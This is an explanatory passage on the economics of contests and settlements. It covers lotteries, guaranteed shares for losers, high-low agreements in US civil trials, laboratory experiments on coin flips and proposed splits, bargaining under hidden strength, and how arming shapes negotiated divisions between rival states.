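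Skaperdas concludes that war is the only option when the object is completely indivisible and payment is impossible. But drawing lots requires neither money nor a divisible object, so the third condition must cover more than a refusal to sell. People who regard a territory as sacred may be as unwilling to gamble with it as to sell it, and then neither payment nor a lottery will work.

A prize can also be hard to share without being strictly indivisible. Skaperdas treats indivisibility as the extreme case of increasing returns, where the whole is worth more than the sum of its parts. A state that holds an entire plain can build a single network of canals and roads, while two states that each hold half will probably build worse ones. He considers increasing returns at least as plausible a cause of fighting as strict indivisibility.

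Increasing returns narrow the range of splits that both rivals would accept, and if they are strong enough, no such split exists. Suppose a fraction f of the prize is worth 100 × f^k. When k = 1, half the prize is worth half as much as the whole, and when k is higher, it is worth less. Each rival still expects 25 from a contest over the whole prize, so it will accept a fraction only if 100 × f^k is at least 25.

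| k | Value of half the prize | Fractions that both prefer to a contest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70.7 | 6% to 94% |
| 1 | 50 | 25% to 75% |
| 1.5 | 35.4 | 40% to 60% |
| 2 | 25 | 50% only |
| 3 | 12.5 | none |

The top row shows the opposite case, diminishing returns, as with farmland when the winner would have more than it could work well and the loser too little. Two halves are then worth 141 together, so the rivals have a reason to divide the land besides the effort they save.

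At k = 3, both rivals would rather compete than take half each, because cutting the prize in two would destroy 75 of its value, more than the contest would waste. But one can take the whole prize and pay the other between 25 and 75, or they can draw lots for it. These deals keep the prize in one piece, so the range for them is as wide as before. Increasing returns therefore lead to a contest only if the rivals also can't use payments or draws.

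Sides that have already armed have less to gain from settling. In Skaperdas's model, they bargain after spending, so a settlement cannot save that effort. If war itself destroys nothing, any degree of increasing returns makes each side prefer war to dividing the prize in proportion to their chances of winning.

Skaperdas points out that two risk-seeking sides would rather fight than divide the prize, though he knows of no evidence that leaders seek risk and doubts that this causes many wars. Such sides could instead satisfy their taste for risk with a lottery, which would waste less than fighting.

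### Guaranteeing the loser a share

Rivals who cannot settle the whole matter in advance can still settle part of it. They let the contest go ahead but agree that the winner will hand some of the prize to the loser. Let W be what the winner ends up with and L what the loser gets, before counting effort. Firm 1's payoff under the simple ratio rule is then

L + (W − L) × x / (x + y) − x

The firm gets L whether it wins or loses, so L has no effect on how hard it competes. Only W − L, the winner-loser gap, depends on its effort. The formula is the one for the original race, with the gap in place of the prize, so each of two equal firms spends a quarter of the gap:

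effort of each firm = (W − L) / 4

Suppose the winner of the patent race keeps 60 and the loser gets 40. The gap is 20, so each firm spends 5 instead of 25. Each firm's expected payoff is then 50 minus 5, or 45, instead of 25.

| Winner and loser get | Gap | Each firm's effort | Each firm's expected payoff | Share of the prize burned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 100 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 90 and 10 | 80 | 20 | 30 | 40% |
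| 75 and 25 | 50 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 25% |
| 60 and 40 | 20 | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| 50 and 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0% |

Each unit that the firms move from the winner's share to the loser's narrows the gap by two and raises each firm's expected payoff by half a unit. The 60–40 deal also limits the damage of losing, since the loser has 35 after subtracting effort and the winner has 55. Skaperdas finds the same effort of 5 and payoff of 45, not counting any other resources they hold, for two armed sides that divide four-fifths of a prize evenly and the rest in proportion to their arms.

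The rule also works with more rivals and in other contests. With n equal rivals and decisiveness r, each spends r(n − 1)/n² times the gap, within the same limits on r as before. If ten firms agree at r = 1 that the winner will get 19 and each loser 9, the gap is 10 and each firm spends 0.9. Each firm's expected payoff is then 9.1, compared with 1 in a race for the whole prize. Two firms in an all-pay auction gain more. Their combined spending equals the gap on average, so a 60–40 deal cuts it from 100 to 20 and raises each firm's expected payoff from zero to 40.

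A guarantee is easier to police than a limit on budgets, because the firms only have to see who won and check that the winner paid. A promise to spend no more than 5 requires each firm to inspect the other's accounts.

The firms may not want to split the prize evenly if some of the effort is useful. An even split removes each firm's reason to do any research, and there is no patent unless someone does it. Suppose the invention needs research worth 15, which the two laboratories can reach by adding their work together. A 65–35 split leaves a gap of 30 between the winner's share and the loser's, which is enough to make each firm spend 7.5.

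### High-low agreements in civil trials

Litigants in the United States sign agreements of this kind before a verdict. In 2004 a semitrailer truck rear-ended a pickup truck stopped in traffic. The truck driver and his insurer admitted liability but disputed how badly the pickup's driver, Delbert Sanders, had injured his back. They offered $500,000 and he demanded $1.3 million. The jury awarded him $5.25 million, which shocked both sides. Sanders received $1.5 million because the parties had agreed beforehand that he would get at least $300,000 and at most $1.5 million, whatever the jury decided.

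Lawyers call this a high-low agreement. The floor works like the loser's guaranteed share, and in return the plaintiff gives up any award above the ceiling. *Trial and Settlement* (Prescott, Spier and Yoon, 2014) was the first systematic study of such agreements. It used a large American insurer's records of claims that closed between January 2004 and March 2009. About 48,000 of these claims were in dispute. The researchers found 246 high-low agreements, and another 689 claims in which at least one side had raised the idea with the other. The average floor was $43,912 and the average ceiling was $161,111.

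The parties to 147 of the agreements later settled in full or through mediation. The other 99 cases went to trial or arbitration. In 68 percent of those, the insurer paid an amount between the floor and the ceiling, so the limits did not affect the payment. It paid exactly the floor in 15 percent of cases and the ceiling in another 15 percent. The records do not show how the payment compared with the limits in the remaining 2 percent.

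Prescott and colleagues mainly explain the agreements as protection against risk. Litigants who agree on what a court is likely to award can save the cost of a trial by settling for a fixed sum. If each side is confident of doing well in court, there may be no sum that both prefer to a trial. They may still fear an extreme verdict, so they agree on a minimum and maximum award and let the jury decide within those limits. If this is right, the agreements should be most common where verdicts are hard to predict and trials are cheap. In the records, the odds of a high-low agreement, or talks about one, rather than an ordinary trial or arbitration were five to nine times as high for such claims as for claims with predictable outcomes and high legal costs. The researchers could not observe the litigants' beliefs or their attitudes to risk, so they say the pattern is consistent with their explanation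 but does not prove it.

They also modelled the trial as a contest in which each side's legal spending raises its chance of a good verdict. Spending rises with the square of the gap between the high and low awards, so halving the gap cuts spending to a quarter. The effect is stronger than under Tullock's rule because each side's chance depends on the difference between the two sides' spending rather than the ratio. In both models, a narrower gap reduces what each side can gain by spending, even when neither can see what the other spends.

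The insurer's records show that opponents who cannot agree on a full settlement will sometimes agree to narrow the gap between winning and losing, but there is little sign that this made them spend less. Prescott and colleagues found no consistent difference in monthly legal spending between claims with an agreement in place and other claims. The parties signed after 32 months on average, about 80 percent of the way to trial, when they had probably already done much of the costly work. The insurer also employed its own lawyers, whose salaries do not fall when a case becomes less important. Litigants who want to save on legal costs have more direct means, such as agreeing to limit the number of witnesses or the hours of testimony.

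Prescott and Spier (2016), in *A Comprehensive Theory of Civil Settlement*, describe a continuum of agreements that each settle part of a dispute and leave the rest to the court. They argue that lawyers and scholars are wrong to present settlement and trial as the only two choices.

### Sharing by results in the laboratory

Experiments with shared prizes have mostly tested a different arrangement, in which each contestant's share depends on performance. Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020), in *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, had 144 students at Purdue University play three contests for a prize of 100, in pairs that changed every round. In one contest, the better performer took the whole prize. In another, performance determined each student's chance of winning it, and in the third, each student's share. Performance was effort multiplied by a random number. Each further unit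 of effort cost more than the last, with effort of 50 costing 25 and effort of 100 costing 100. Luck played a small part in half of the sessions and a large part in the other half.

The table gives the percentage of the prize that each pair burned, worked out from the average payoffs that Cason and colleagues report.

| Contest | Small luck: predicted | Small luck: observed | Large luck: predicted | Large luck: observed |
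|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better performer takes all | 100% | 87% | 50% | 58% |
| Lottery for the whole prize | 24% | 61% | 19% | 48% |
| Shares in proportion to performance | 24% | 46% | 19% | 42% |

The theory again predicts the same effort in the lottery as in the proportional contest, but in both sets of sessions the students made less effort when competing for shares. Their payoffs were also higher, though the gain was not statistically significant when luck played a large part. Payoffs varied much less too. When luck played a small part, their standard deviation was 16.5 in the proportional contest and 49.7 in the lottery.

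Part of the difference may come from the desire to win. Cason and colleagues also asked the students to compete for a prize of zero, and nearly 60 percent spent money on it. Those who spent more on the zero prize also made more effort in the other contests, and the link was about twice as strong in the lottery as in the proportional contest. Dividing a prize by shares produces no outright winner, which may make it less attractive to people who compete for the sake of winning.

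Pairs still wasted more than 40 percent of the prize when they shared it by performance, because greater effort earned a larger share. The experiment therefore does not test a split the rivals fix in advance, or a guarantee that narrows the gap between winner and loser. It suggests that sharing may curb the overspending that lotteries cause, but pairs still wasted about twice the predicted amount.

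Sharing the prize by performance can raise total effort when people choose whether to compete. In an earlier experiment, *Entry into winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2010) found that proportional prizes drew more entrants and more total achievement than a single prize of the same size. Weaker contestants were less likely to give up because they could expect at least a small share. An employer or research sponsor might want the extra effort, but it would leave rivals whose efforts cancel out worse off.

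A guarantee to losers can attract entrants in the same way. If the two firms in the patent race promise 40 to anyone who competes and loses, a third firm could enter, spend almost nothing and claim the 40. To prevent this, the firms have to name in advance who qualifies.

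## Rivals of unequal or hidden strength

Two equal firms can settle the patent race with a coin toss. A firm with a much better laboratory will refuse the toss if it expects racing to earn it more than half the patent's value, but it would accept a lottery with better odds. Agreeing on the odds is harder when firms do not know how strong their rival is, because each can gain by misleading the other.

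### Why a strong firm refuses a fair coin

In Cornes and Hartley's contest between unequal rivals, let each unit of firm 1's effort count a times as much as a unit of firm 2's. If the firms spend x and y, firm 1 wins with chance ax / (ax + y), and the stopping conditions from the equal race become

firm 1: 100 × ay / (ax + y)² = 1

firm 2: 100 × ax / (ax + y)² = 1

Both conditions hold only if x equals y, so the two firms spend the same amount, 100a / (1 + a)². The stronger firm wins more often because its money achieves more, with a chance of a / (1 + a). Subtracting effort from expected winnings gives

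contest payoff of firm 1 = 100 × a² / (1 + a)²

contest payoff of firm 2 = 100 × 1 / (1 + a)²

A fair coin toss is worth 50 to each firm. Firm 2 always prefers it to racing, since its contest payoff is at most 25. Firm 1 refuses once a² / (1 + a)² exceeds one half, which happens when a exceeds 1 + √2, or about 2.41.

| Firm 1's advantage (a) | Firm 1's contest payoff | Firm 2's contest payoff | Chances for firm 1 that suit both | Fair coin acceptable? |
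|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 25% to 75% | yes |
| 1.5 | 36 | 16 | 36% to 84% | yes |
| 2.41 | 50 | 8.6 | 50% to 91.4% | just |
| 3 | 56.25 | 6.25 | 56.25% to 93.75% | no |
| 4 | 64 | 4 | 64% to 96% | no |
| 9 | 81 | 1 | 81% to 99% | no |

At a = 3, any lottery that gives firm 1 a chance between 56.25 and 93.75 percent leaves both firms better off than racing. An even split would leave firm 1 worse off. The midpoint of the range, 75 percent, is also firm 1's chance of winning the race, and the two are equal at every value of a. Unequal firms can therefore always settle with a lottery that has the same odds as the race, because each keeps its chance of winning and saves its effort. The range narrows as the firms become more unequal, because they would have spent less on the race.

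### The coin-flip experiment

Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2014), in *When Parity Promotes Peace*, derive the threshold for a fair coin and test it in the laboratory. They trace the idea to Nietzsche, who thought that justice begins among parties of roughly equal power. They also apply it to the Oracle at Delphi, treating its answers as a random device that Greek city-states could use to settle disputes. A state much stronger than its rival would have had no reason to accept such an answer. By the third century BCE, after Greece had become unified, people consulted the Oracle mainly on religious and personal matters. This change fits the theory, but unification would have reduced the Oracle's role in disputes between cities anyway.

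The experiment used 180 students at a private American university. They competed in pairs for a prize of 100 under the ratio rule, for 30 rounds. In some sessions the strong player's effort counted 1.5 times as much as the weak player's, and in others four times as much. Half the sessions had only the contest. In the other half, both players first chose whether to let a fair coin flip decide who got the prize. If both agreed, the result was binding, and if either refused, they went on to the contest. After 15 rounds the players swapped roles and changed partners.

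The theory predicts that players with strengths of 1.5 to 1 will always toss the coin, since the strong player expects 36 from fighting and 50 from the toss. At 4 to 1, the strong player expects 64 from fighting and should always refuse the toss.

| | Strengths 1.5 to 1 | Strengths 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted conflict rate with the coin available | 0% | 100% |
| Observed conflict rate | 40% | 63% |
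| How often strong players refused the coin | 33% | 60% |
| How often weak players refused the coin | 13% | 6% |
| Pair's average joint payoff without the coin | 44.9 | 54.8 |
| Pair's average joint payoff with the coin | 75.8 | 76.1 |

Unequal pairs fought more often than nearly equal ones, as predicted, and strong players started most of the fights. But very unequal pairs settled more than a third of the time, although in theory they never should. The option of a coin flip raised joint payoffs by 39 percent for very unequal pairs and 69 percent for nearly equal ones. Almost all of this gain came from avoiding contests, since pairs that did fight spent about as much as pairs who never had the option.

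Kimbrough and colleagues doubt that attitudes to fairness or risk explain the gap between prediction and behaviour. A dislike of inequality or risk would have made both kinds of pair fight less than predicted, and spite would have made both fight more. They offer two other explanations. One is that players made mistakes, which can move the rate in only one direction when the predicted rate is zero or 100 percent. The other is that strong players had little at stake. In theory, choosing wrongly left them 14 worse off in either kind of pair, while a fight left the weak player 34 or 46 worse off.

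Overspending further weakened strong players' incentive to fight. In the 4-to-1 sessions without a coin, they earned 55.2 on average instead of the predicted 64, only about 5 more than a coin toss would have brought them. This helps to explain why very unequal pairs settled so often, but not why a third of the strong players in nearly equal pairs refused a coin that was clearly better for them. In the very unequal pairs, strong players refused the coin more often as the rounds went on, so inexperience may explain some of the unexpected settlements.

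### Free bargaining and outside proposals

Kimbrough and colleagues offered only a fair coin and left biased ones to later research. Their experiment therefore does not show whether unequal rivals fight because they are unequal or because a fair coin does not suit them. Political scientists have long disagreed about the effect of inequality. Balance-of-power theorists hold that equality prevents war, because neither side can be confident of winning. Power-transition theorists think war is most likely when two states are of similar strength, for instance when a rising state catches up with a dominant one. Donald Wittman argued in 1979 that the balance of strength should make no difference. If one side grows stronger, it will demand more and its rival will concede more, so they have as much reason to settle as before.

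Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015), in *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, tested these views with 288 students in Munich. Pairs competed for 549 points, and the two players had different costs per unit of effort, which both knew. The costs were 4 and 5 in nearly equal pairs and 2 and 7 in very unequal pairs, which have the same effect on payoffs as a = 1.25 and a = 3.5 respectively. Students played 30 rounds, with a new partner and newly drawn roles in each.

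For half the pairs, the computer proposed a split of the prize before any contest, and it took effect only if both players accepted. Each player's share matched their chance of winning the contest, which meant 305 and 244 points in nearly equal pairs and 427 and 122 in very unequal ones. The other pairs bargained freely. Each player named a demand without seeing the other's, and both received what they asked for if the demands added up to no more than the 549-point prize. Otherwise they went to the contest. The table shows how often pairs ended up in the contest.

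| | Nearly equal | Very unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Outside proposal | 33.6% | 35.9% |
| Free bargaining | 26.9% | 53.2% |

With an outside proposal, the balance of power made no significant difference, as Wittman had argued. With free bargaining, very unequal pairs fought about twice as often as nearly equal ones, even though a wide range of divisions was predicted to leave unequal players better off than fighting. The outside proposal helped very unequal pairs but slightly hurt nearly equal ones.

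Half the prize was the obvious demand for nearly equal players. Two-thirds of their demands were for half, and 46 percent of pairs split the prize evenly. In very unequal pairs, the strong player expects 332 points from fighting, more than half of the 549-point prize, so an even split is outside the bargaining range. Only 13 percent of demands in these pairs were for half, and the rest varied widely. When these pairs did agree, the strong player received 312 points on average and the weak player 178. Strong players who fought earned about 318 and weak ones about 3, so the weak players captured the whole gain from settling. The pairs that agreed also left 11 percent of the prize unclaimed, because their demands added up to less than the full amount.

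Outside proposals failed mostly because weak players turned them down. Weak players refused about 30 percent of the time in nearly equal pairs and 33 percent in very unequal ones, while strong players refused only about 10 percent of the time. A weak player who turned down 122 points gave up a guaranteed payoff for a contest worth 27 in theory. Herbst and colleagues suggest that some people care about coming out ahead. A weak player who accepts the proposal is sure to finish behind the strong one, but might finish ahead by fighting. Refusals by weak players fell to about 20 percent in later rounds, as they gained experience.

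Further sessions tested different proposals. When nearly equal players were offered an even split, the strong player refused 35 percent of the time and the weak player 8 percent, and the conflict rate was no lower than before. When very unequal players were offered the 305–244 split designed for near equals, the strong player refused 45 percent of the time. When near equals were offered the lopsided 427–122 split, the weak player refused 62 percent of the time. In other sessions, players bargained freely but were shown the computer's split as a suggestion. Very unequal pairs still fought 51 percent of the time, so suggesting a sensible split did little good while each player could still ask for more.

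A mediator therefore needs to know how strong the two sides are, and must make them a single proposal that they can only accept or refuse. In Munich the computer had each player's exact costs, but real mediators must often ask the rivals, who have reason to lie.

### Posing as strong

Suppose each firm knows how much the patent is worth to itself but not to its rival. A firm that values the patent more will spend more to win it, so a high value works like strength. *Peace through bribing* (Lu, Lu and Riis, 2021) studies this situation when the contest is an all-pay auction. Before it starts, firm 1 can make a single offer to pay firm 2 to withdraw. If firm 2 accepts, firm 1 takes the patent without a race; otherwise they compete.

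In one of their examples, both firms know that the patent is worth 30 to firm 1. Firm 1 knows only that its value to firm 2 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Firm 1's best offer is about 12.2. Firm 2 accepts if its value is below 26.6, which happens about 27 percent of the time.

If firm 2 refuses, firm 1 learns that its rival's value is at least 26.6 and probably much higher. Firm 1 then spends nothing 46 percent of the time, whereas without talks it would always have spent something. Firm 2 anticipates this when it considers the offer. With a value of 26.6, it would expect 9.1 from a race without talks, but it expects 12.2 after refusing because firm 1 often spends nothing. Firm 1 must therefore pay more than firm 2 would have expected from a race without talks.

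Firm 1 can also gain by looking stronger than it is. If firm 2 believes firm 1 values the patent highly, it expects a costly fight and will settle for less. The patent is actually worth 30 to firm 1. The table shows what happens to the same offer of 12.2 when firm 2 holds different beliefs about that value.

| Firm 2 believes firm 1's value is | Chance that firm 2 accepts | Firm 1's expected payoff |
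|---|---|---|
| 30 | 27% | 4.7 |
| 60 | 57% | 10.1 |
| 88 or more | 100% | 17.8 |

Whatever its strength, firm 1 would like firm 2 to believe the bottom row, so firm 2 has no reason to take a claim of strength at face value. Lu and colleagues prove that the size of firm 1's offer never reveals its exact strength either. If each level of strength had its own offer, firm 1 could copy the offer of a slightly weaker firm. Firm 1 would then pay less if firm 2 accepted. If firm 2 refused, it would underestimate firm 1 and compete less hard, and firm 1 would be sure to win. Whenever an agreement might fail, firm 1 uses at most two different offers. If there are two, a weaker firm 1 makes the lower one, which firm 2 sometimes refuses, and a stronger firm 1 makes the higher one, which firm 2 always accepts. The losses from hidden strength therefore fall mainly on a weaker firm 1, which cannot afford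 an offer that is sure to be accepted.

### Pretending to be weak

A firm that expects to fight may prefer to look weak, because its rival will then spend less. *Necessary and sufficient conditions for peace* (Zheng, 2019) analyses this incentive when a mediator proposes how to split the prize before an all-pay auction. Here the patent is worth the same to both firms, but a strong firm pays less for the same effort.

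Suppose each firm is strong or weak with equal chances and knows only its own strength. An effort that costs a weak firm 100 costs a strong one 40. If the firms race without negotiating first, a strong firm expects 30 and a weak firm nothing. An offer of 50 each is more than either kind of firm expects from the race, but a strong firm may still refuse it, depending on what it thinks its rival would infer from a refusal.

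If the rival would take refusal as a sign of strength, it would compete accordingly, and the strong firm would again expect 30, so it accepts 50. But if the strong firm thinks its rival would take refusal as a sign of weakness, it refuses 50 and races. A weak firm never makes an effort that costs it more than the patent is worth, so the rival sees no reason to exceed that level. The strong firm can match this effort for 40 and win for certain, which leaves it with 60.

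Zheng calls peace implementable if some proposal exists that everyone would accept, given suitable shared expectations about what would follow a refusal. Peace is securable if some proposal exists that everyone would accept whatever they expected to follow a refusal. In the example, peace is implementable but not securable. To ensure that neither firm refuses out of optimism about what would follow, the mediator would have to offer each firm 60, or 120 in total.

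The same arithmetic gives a general rule when both firms' strengths lie in the same range. If an effort that costs the weakest possible firm 100 costs the strongest a fraction f of that, the strongest firm hopes to get 100 × (1 − f) by refusing to split the prize. Two such claims total at most 100 only if f is at least one half, so peace can be secured if and only if the weakest possible firm is at least half as strong as the strongest.

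This rule does not depend on how likely a firm is to be weak. Suppose the rule is met, and then a one-in-a-million chance arises that either firm is only half as strong as the weakest firm previously thought possible. Peace can no longer be secured, because a strong firm can now hope that its rival will mistake it for that very weak one.

Making peace implementable is much easier, but even this fails when most firms are weak, because a firm known to be strong still expects many rivals to give up. In the example, its payoff after refusing is 60 times the chance that its rival is weak, or 54 if nine firms in ten are weak. The mediator cannot tell who is strong, so it would have to offer both firms 54. An even split gives each firm only 50, so it stops working once more than five firms in six are weak.

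Implementability is probably the more realistic standard in most disputes. Weak firms gain the most from an even split, so it would be odd for a rival to read a refusal as a sign of weakness. Zheng also notes that the usual restrictions on what players may reasonably infer do not change the condition for implementability. But if a proposal always succeeds, nobody observes what follows a refusal, so a mediator cannot check that the two sides expect the same thing, and one optimistic side is enough to start the contest.

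### Peace by paying and peace by asking

Lu and colleagues apply Zheng's two standards to their own model, in which the firms deal directly with each other, and show that a bribe can never secure peace. Suppose firm 1 offers 10 whatever its strength, and firm 2 always accepts. Firm 1 might offer 9 instead, and firm 2 would accept that too if it believed the lower offer came from a very strong rival. Whatever the usual bribe is, firm 2 would accept a slightly lower one under some belief about firm 1's strength, so firm 1 always has a possible reason to offer less.

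A bribe can still make peace implementable if the firms have suitable expectations. Firm 1 must then pay the same amount whatever its value for the patent, so the bribe cannot exceed the lowest value it might have. Firm 2 will withdraw without a bribe if firm 1 is likely enough to be strong, which means that firm 2's highest possible value, multiplied by the average of the reciprocal of firm 1's value, is at most 1. If this condition fails and firm 1's value might be as low as zero, no bribe can guarantee peace, because firm 1 would not pay for a patent it considered worthless.

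Lu and colleagues find, counterintuitively, that a stronger firm 2 can spoil a peace secured by a bribe, whereas with Zheng's mediator, making either side more likely to be strong never spoils an implementable peace. In the example where firm 1's lowest value is 30, they move some of the probability on very low values for firm 2 to values just below 30. Firm 1 can then do better with a larger bribe of about 13.5, because many of the firms whose values have risen accept it. The weakest kind of firm 1 therefore gains more than before by departing from the agreed bribe, enough to break the agreement.

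Firm 1 can also ask for money instead of offering it, and withdraw if firm 2 pays, leaving firm 2 with the patent. This can prevent a race. Suppose the patent is worth between 65 and 80 to firm 1 and between 60 and 70 to firm 2, with all values in each range equally likely. Firm 1 asks for 60, and firm 2 pays whatever its value, gaining between 0 and 10. A lower request would bring in less money, and a higher one would lead firm 2 to compete when its value is lowest. Unlike a briber, firm 1 has nothing to gain by departing slightly from the usual request.

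The conditions for this are strict. In any peace that survives reasonable beliefs about unexpected requests, firm 1 asks for exactly firm 2's lowest possible value. Firm 1's highest possible value must be above that amount but no more than twice as high, and firm 1 must not gain by asking for more. For the peace to be secure, the weakest kind of firm 2 must also expect to gain nothing from a race, even if firm 1 mistook it for the strongest. If firm 1's lowest possible value is no higher than firm 2's, the gap between firm 1's highest and lowest possible values can be no larger than firm 2's lowest. Lu and colleagues also assume that firm 1 can commit itself to asking, and that a firm withdraws once it has been paid.

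## Bargaining after both sides have armed

Rivals who settle before anyone spends save all the effort a contest would have taken. Many rivals negotiate only later. States raise armies before they discuss a border, and companies pay lawyers before they discuss a lawsuit. A division agreed after the rivals have spent on their ability to win is an armed settlement. It can still prevent a fight, but it cannot recover the effort already spent. The prospect of bargaining can also lead rivals to spend more than they would have spent on fighting.

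### How arms move the bargaining range

In the main model of Skaperdas, two sides contest a prize worth T, and each first decides how much to spend on arms. Each then chooses war or talks, and war starts if either side chooses it. A side's chance of winning is its share of total arms, as in the simple ratio rule. War damages the prize, so the winner gets only a fraction φ of it. In the examples below, T is 100 and φ is 0.8, so war destroys 20.

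Suppose A has spent 30 on arms and B has spent 10. A would win a war three times in four and expects 60 from it, while B expects 20. Both have already paid for their arms, so that cost no longer affects whether they settle or fight. A will accept any share of at least 60 and B any share of at least 20, so A's share can lie between 60 and 80. If B had spent another 10, A's share would have had to lie between 48 and 68. The range would have moved 12 in B's favour, which is more than the extra arms cost, even if no war took place.

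The range is 20 wide in both cases, the amount that war would destroy. Before arming, it is 60 wide. Each side would spend 20 on arms and expect 20 from a war after all costs, so both would accept any split that gives each side between 20 and 80. The 40 they spend on arms between them accounts for the difference.

Both sides would gain from a limit on arms, but Skaperdas assumes that nobody can enforce one. Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain why this is plausible between sovereign states. States have no authority above them, so they must enforce any contract themselves through the threat of force. A treaty that abolished arms would therefore remove the means of enforcing it.

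### The rule for dividing the prize

The bargaining range does not determine which split the two sides will choose. They need some shared expectation about that, and the expectation affects how much they arm. Skaperdas considers a family of division rules in which relative arms have a weight of γ:

A's share = γ × (A's arms / total arms) + (1 − γ) / 2

At γ = 0, the sides split the prize evenly whatever they have spent. At γ = 1, they divide it in proportion to their arms. If they give each side what it expects from war and split the 20 saved by avoiding it equally, A gets 80 times its chance of winning, plus 10. This is the formula with γ = 0.8, and in general the rule corresponds to γ = φ. Skaperdas regards this rule as the best justified in economic theory, because every standard bargaining theory that treats the two sides alike leads to it in this model.

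The part of the share that equals (1 − γ)/2 works like a loser's guaranteed share, so the two sides compete only for the remaining γT, and each spends a quarter of that:

arms of each side under settlement = γT / 4

payoff of each side under settlement = T/2 − γT/4 = (2 − γ)T / 4

If they expect war, they compete for φT. Each spends φT/4 and wins half the time, so its payoff is also φT/4.

| Outcome | Each side's arms | Each side's payoff | Lost to arms and destruction |
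|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement, γ = 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Settlement, γ = 0.8 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Settlement, γ = 1 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| War | 20 | 20 | 60 |

Each side arms more for a settlement than for a war whenever γ is greater than φ. At γ = 1, for example, each side spends 25 to prepare for a settlement and 20 to prepare for a war. This is because an extra unit of arms increases a side's share of the full 100 in a settlement, but in a war it only raises the chance of winning 80. Both sides are still better off settling, because they avoid the destruction.

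Settlement is worse than war only if the weight γ exceeds 2 − φ, or 1.2 in this example. A weight above 1 means that a small lead in arms earns a more than proportional share. At γ = 1.3, each side spends 32.5 and ends up with 17.5, less than the 20 it would get from war. Once armed, however, neither side would attack, because an even split brings 50 and a war only 40 on average. To avoid this outcome, a side would have to rule out talks before arming. Skaperdas considers such a high weight abnormal when the rivals meet only once.

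The sides may also be unsure which rule they will use. If there is an even chance that they will split the prize equally and an even chance that they will divide it by arms, they behave as if γ were 0.5, and each spends 12.5.

When the two sides split the savings from avoiding war, each spends less on arms the more destructive a war would be. With a prize of 100, each side spends 12.5 on arms and is left with 37.5 if war would destroy half the prize. If war would destroy four-fifths of it, each spends 5 and is left with 45. In the patent race, by contrast, the closing cost raised effort because only the loser paid it.

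The zero in the table's top row also requires that neither side would attack an unarmed rival. If both had disarmed in the expectation of an even split, one could spend a cent on arms, start a war and take 80 instead of 50. At φ = 0.8, the rule must give arms a weight of at least 0.2 to remove the gain from attacking. At a weight of 0.2, each side spends 5 and keeps 45. If one side instead spent 15 and attacked, it would win three times in four, for an expected prize of 60, and would also be left with 45 after paying for its arms. A rule that ignores arms prevents attack only if war would destroy at least half the prize.

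### Norms against threats

In this model, the standard bargaining theories all lead to the same division because the prize can pass from one side to the other without loss. They lead to different divisions when each additional piece of the prize is worth less than the one before. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, study this case with two parties who dispute some land. Each party divides its workers' time between making guns and farming, so every gun reduces the harvest.

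They compare three rules for dividing the land. Each rule starts from a party's threat payoff, which is what the party expects to get from fighting, or from its ideal payoff, which is the most it could get if its rival received only what the rival expects from fighting.

- *Split the surplus* gives both parties the same gain over their threat payoffs.
- *Equal sacrifice* makes both parties fall short of their ideal payoffs by the same amount.
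- The *Kalai–Smorodinsky* rule, named after the two economists who proposed it, gives each party the same fraction of the distance from its threat payoff to its ideal payoff.

Suppose that all the land is worth 100 to either party and that value rises as the square root of the area, so a quarter of the land is worth 50. A has more guns and would win a fight 60 percent of the time, so the threat payoffs are 60 for A and 40 for B. If B received only 40, it would need 16 percent of the land, and A's remaining 84 percent would be worth 91.7, which is A's ideal payoff. B's ideal payoff, calculated the same way, is 80. The table leaves out the cost of the guns.

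| Rule | A's share of the land | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the surplus | 64% | 80 | 60 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 61% | 78 | 63 |
| Equal sacrifice | 58% | 76 | 65 |

A's lead in guns raised its chance of winning to 10 percentage points above even. A gains 14 points of land under the first rule but only 8 under the last, equal sacrifice, so it has less reason to build guns under that rule.

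Anbarci and colleagues prove that two identical parties build the most guns under the split-the-surplus rule, fewer under Kalai–Smorodinsky and the fewest under equal sacrifice. In equilibrium, both parties build the same number of guns and each gets half the land under every rule, so the rules differ only in how much the parties spend on guns. Both parties therefore end up poorer under rules that give more weight to threats, with the lowest payoffs under split-the-surplus and the highest under equal sacrifice.

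This ranking can fail when the parties are very unequal, because the stronger one may prefer a rule that rewards its strength. In numerical examples, it failed only when the inequality was large, and neither the split-the-surplus rule nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule was ever the best for both sides. A later paper, *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, adds trade between the two sides. If the gains from trade are large, the equal-sacrifice rule, the split-the-surplus rule or both can support peace without arms. If the gains are small, both sides arm under every rule in the paper.

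Anbarci and colleagues use the result to explain why diplomats condemn threats while their governments go on arming. Such statements could help to maintain a custom of settling disputes without much regard to who is stronger, even though they may look hypocritical. The paper quotes the article of Japan's constitution that renounces war and the threat of force, and notes that Japan nevertheless has armed forces. The proofs show what such a custom would be worth, but not that diplomatic language sustains one, and the paper offers no evidence on how much countries with different customs spend on arms.

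Skaperdas thinks the result bears on a dispute among scholars of international relations. Realists hold that military power decides what states get, while constructivists stress shared norms. In his model both matter, because arms fix the range of possible settlements and a norm selects one of them. The norm also affects how much both sides arm, so two equal states can end up with the same relative power after spending very different amounts on arms.

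### War as a way to stop paying for arms

If two rivals meet only once, avoiding destruction is reason enough for both to settle. If they meet repeatedly, a settlement this year leaves the dispute open, and each side must arm again next year to get as good a deal, whereas a war may end the dispute for good. Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas made this argument in *Conflict without misperceptions or incomplete information* (2000), using a model with a limited number of periods.

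Suppose the prize yields 100 this year and 100 next year. A war this year destroys 20 of this year's prize and eliminates the loser, so the winner gets all of next year's prize without arming. If the sides settle this year, they must arm again next year. If they then split the savings from avoiding war, each spends 20 on arms and gets half the prize, for a payoff of 30 that year.

Once both sides have armed equally this year, each expects war to bring 40 this year and 50 next year, while a settlement would bring 50 this year and 30 next year. A side that values both years equally prefers war, which brings a total of 90 rather than 80, but one that values next year less than half as much as this year prefers to settle.

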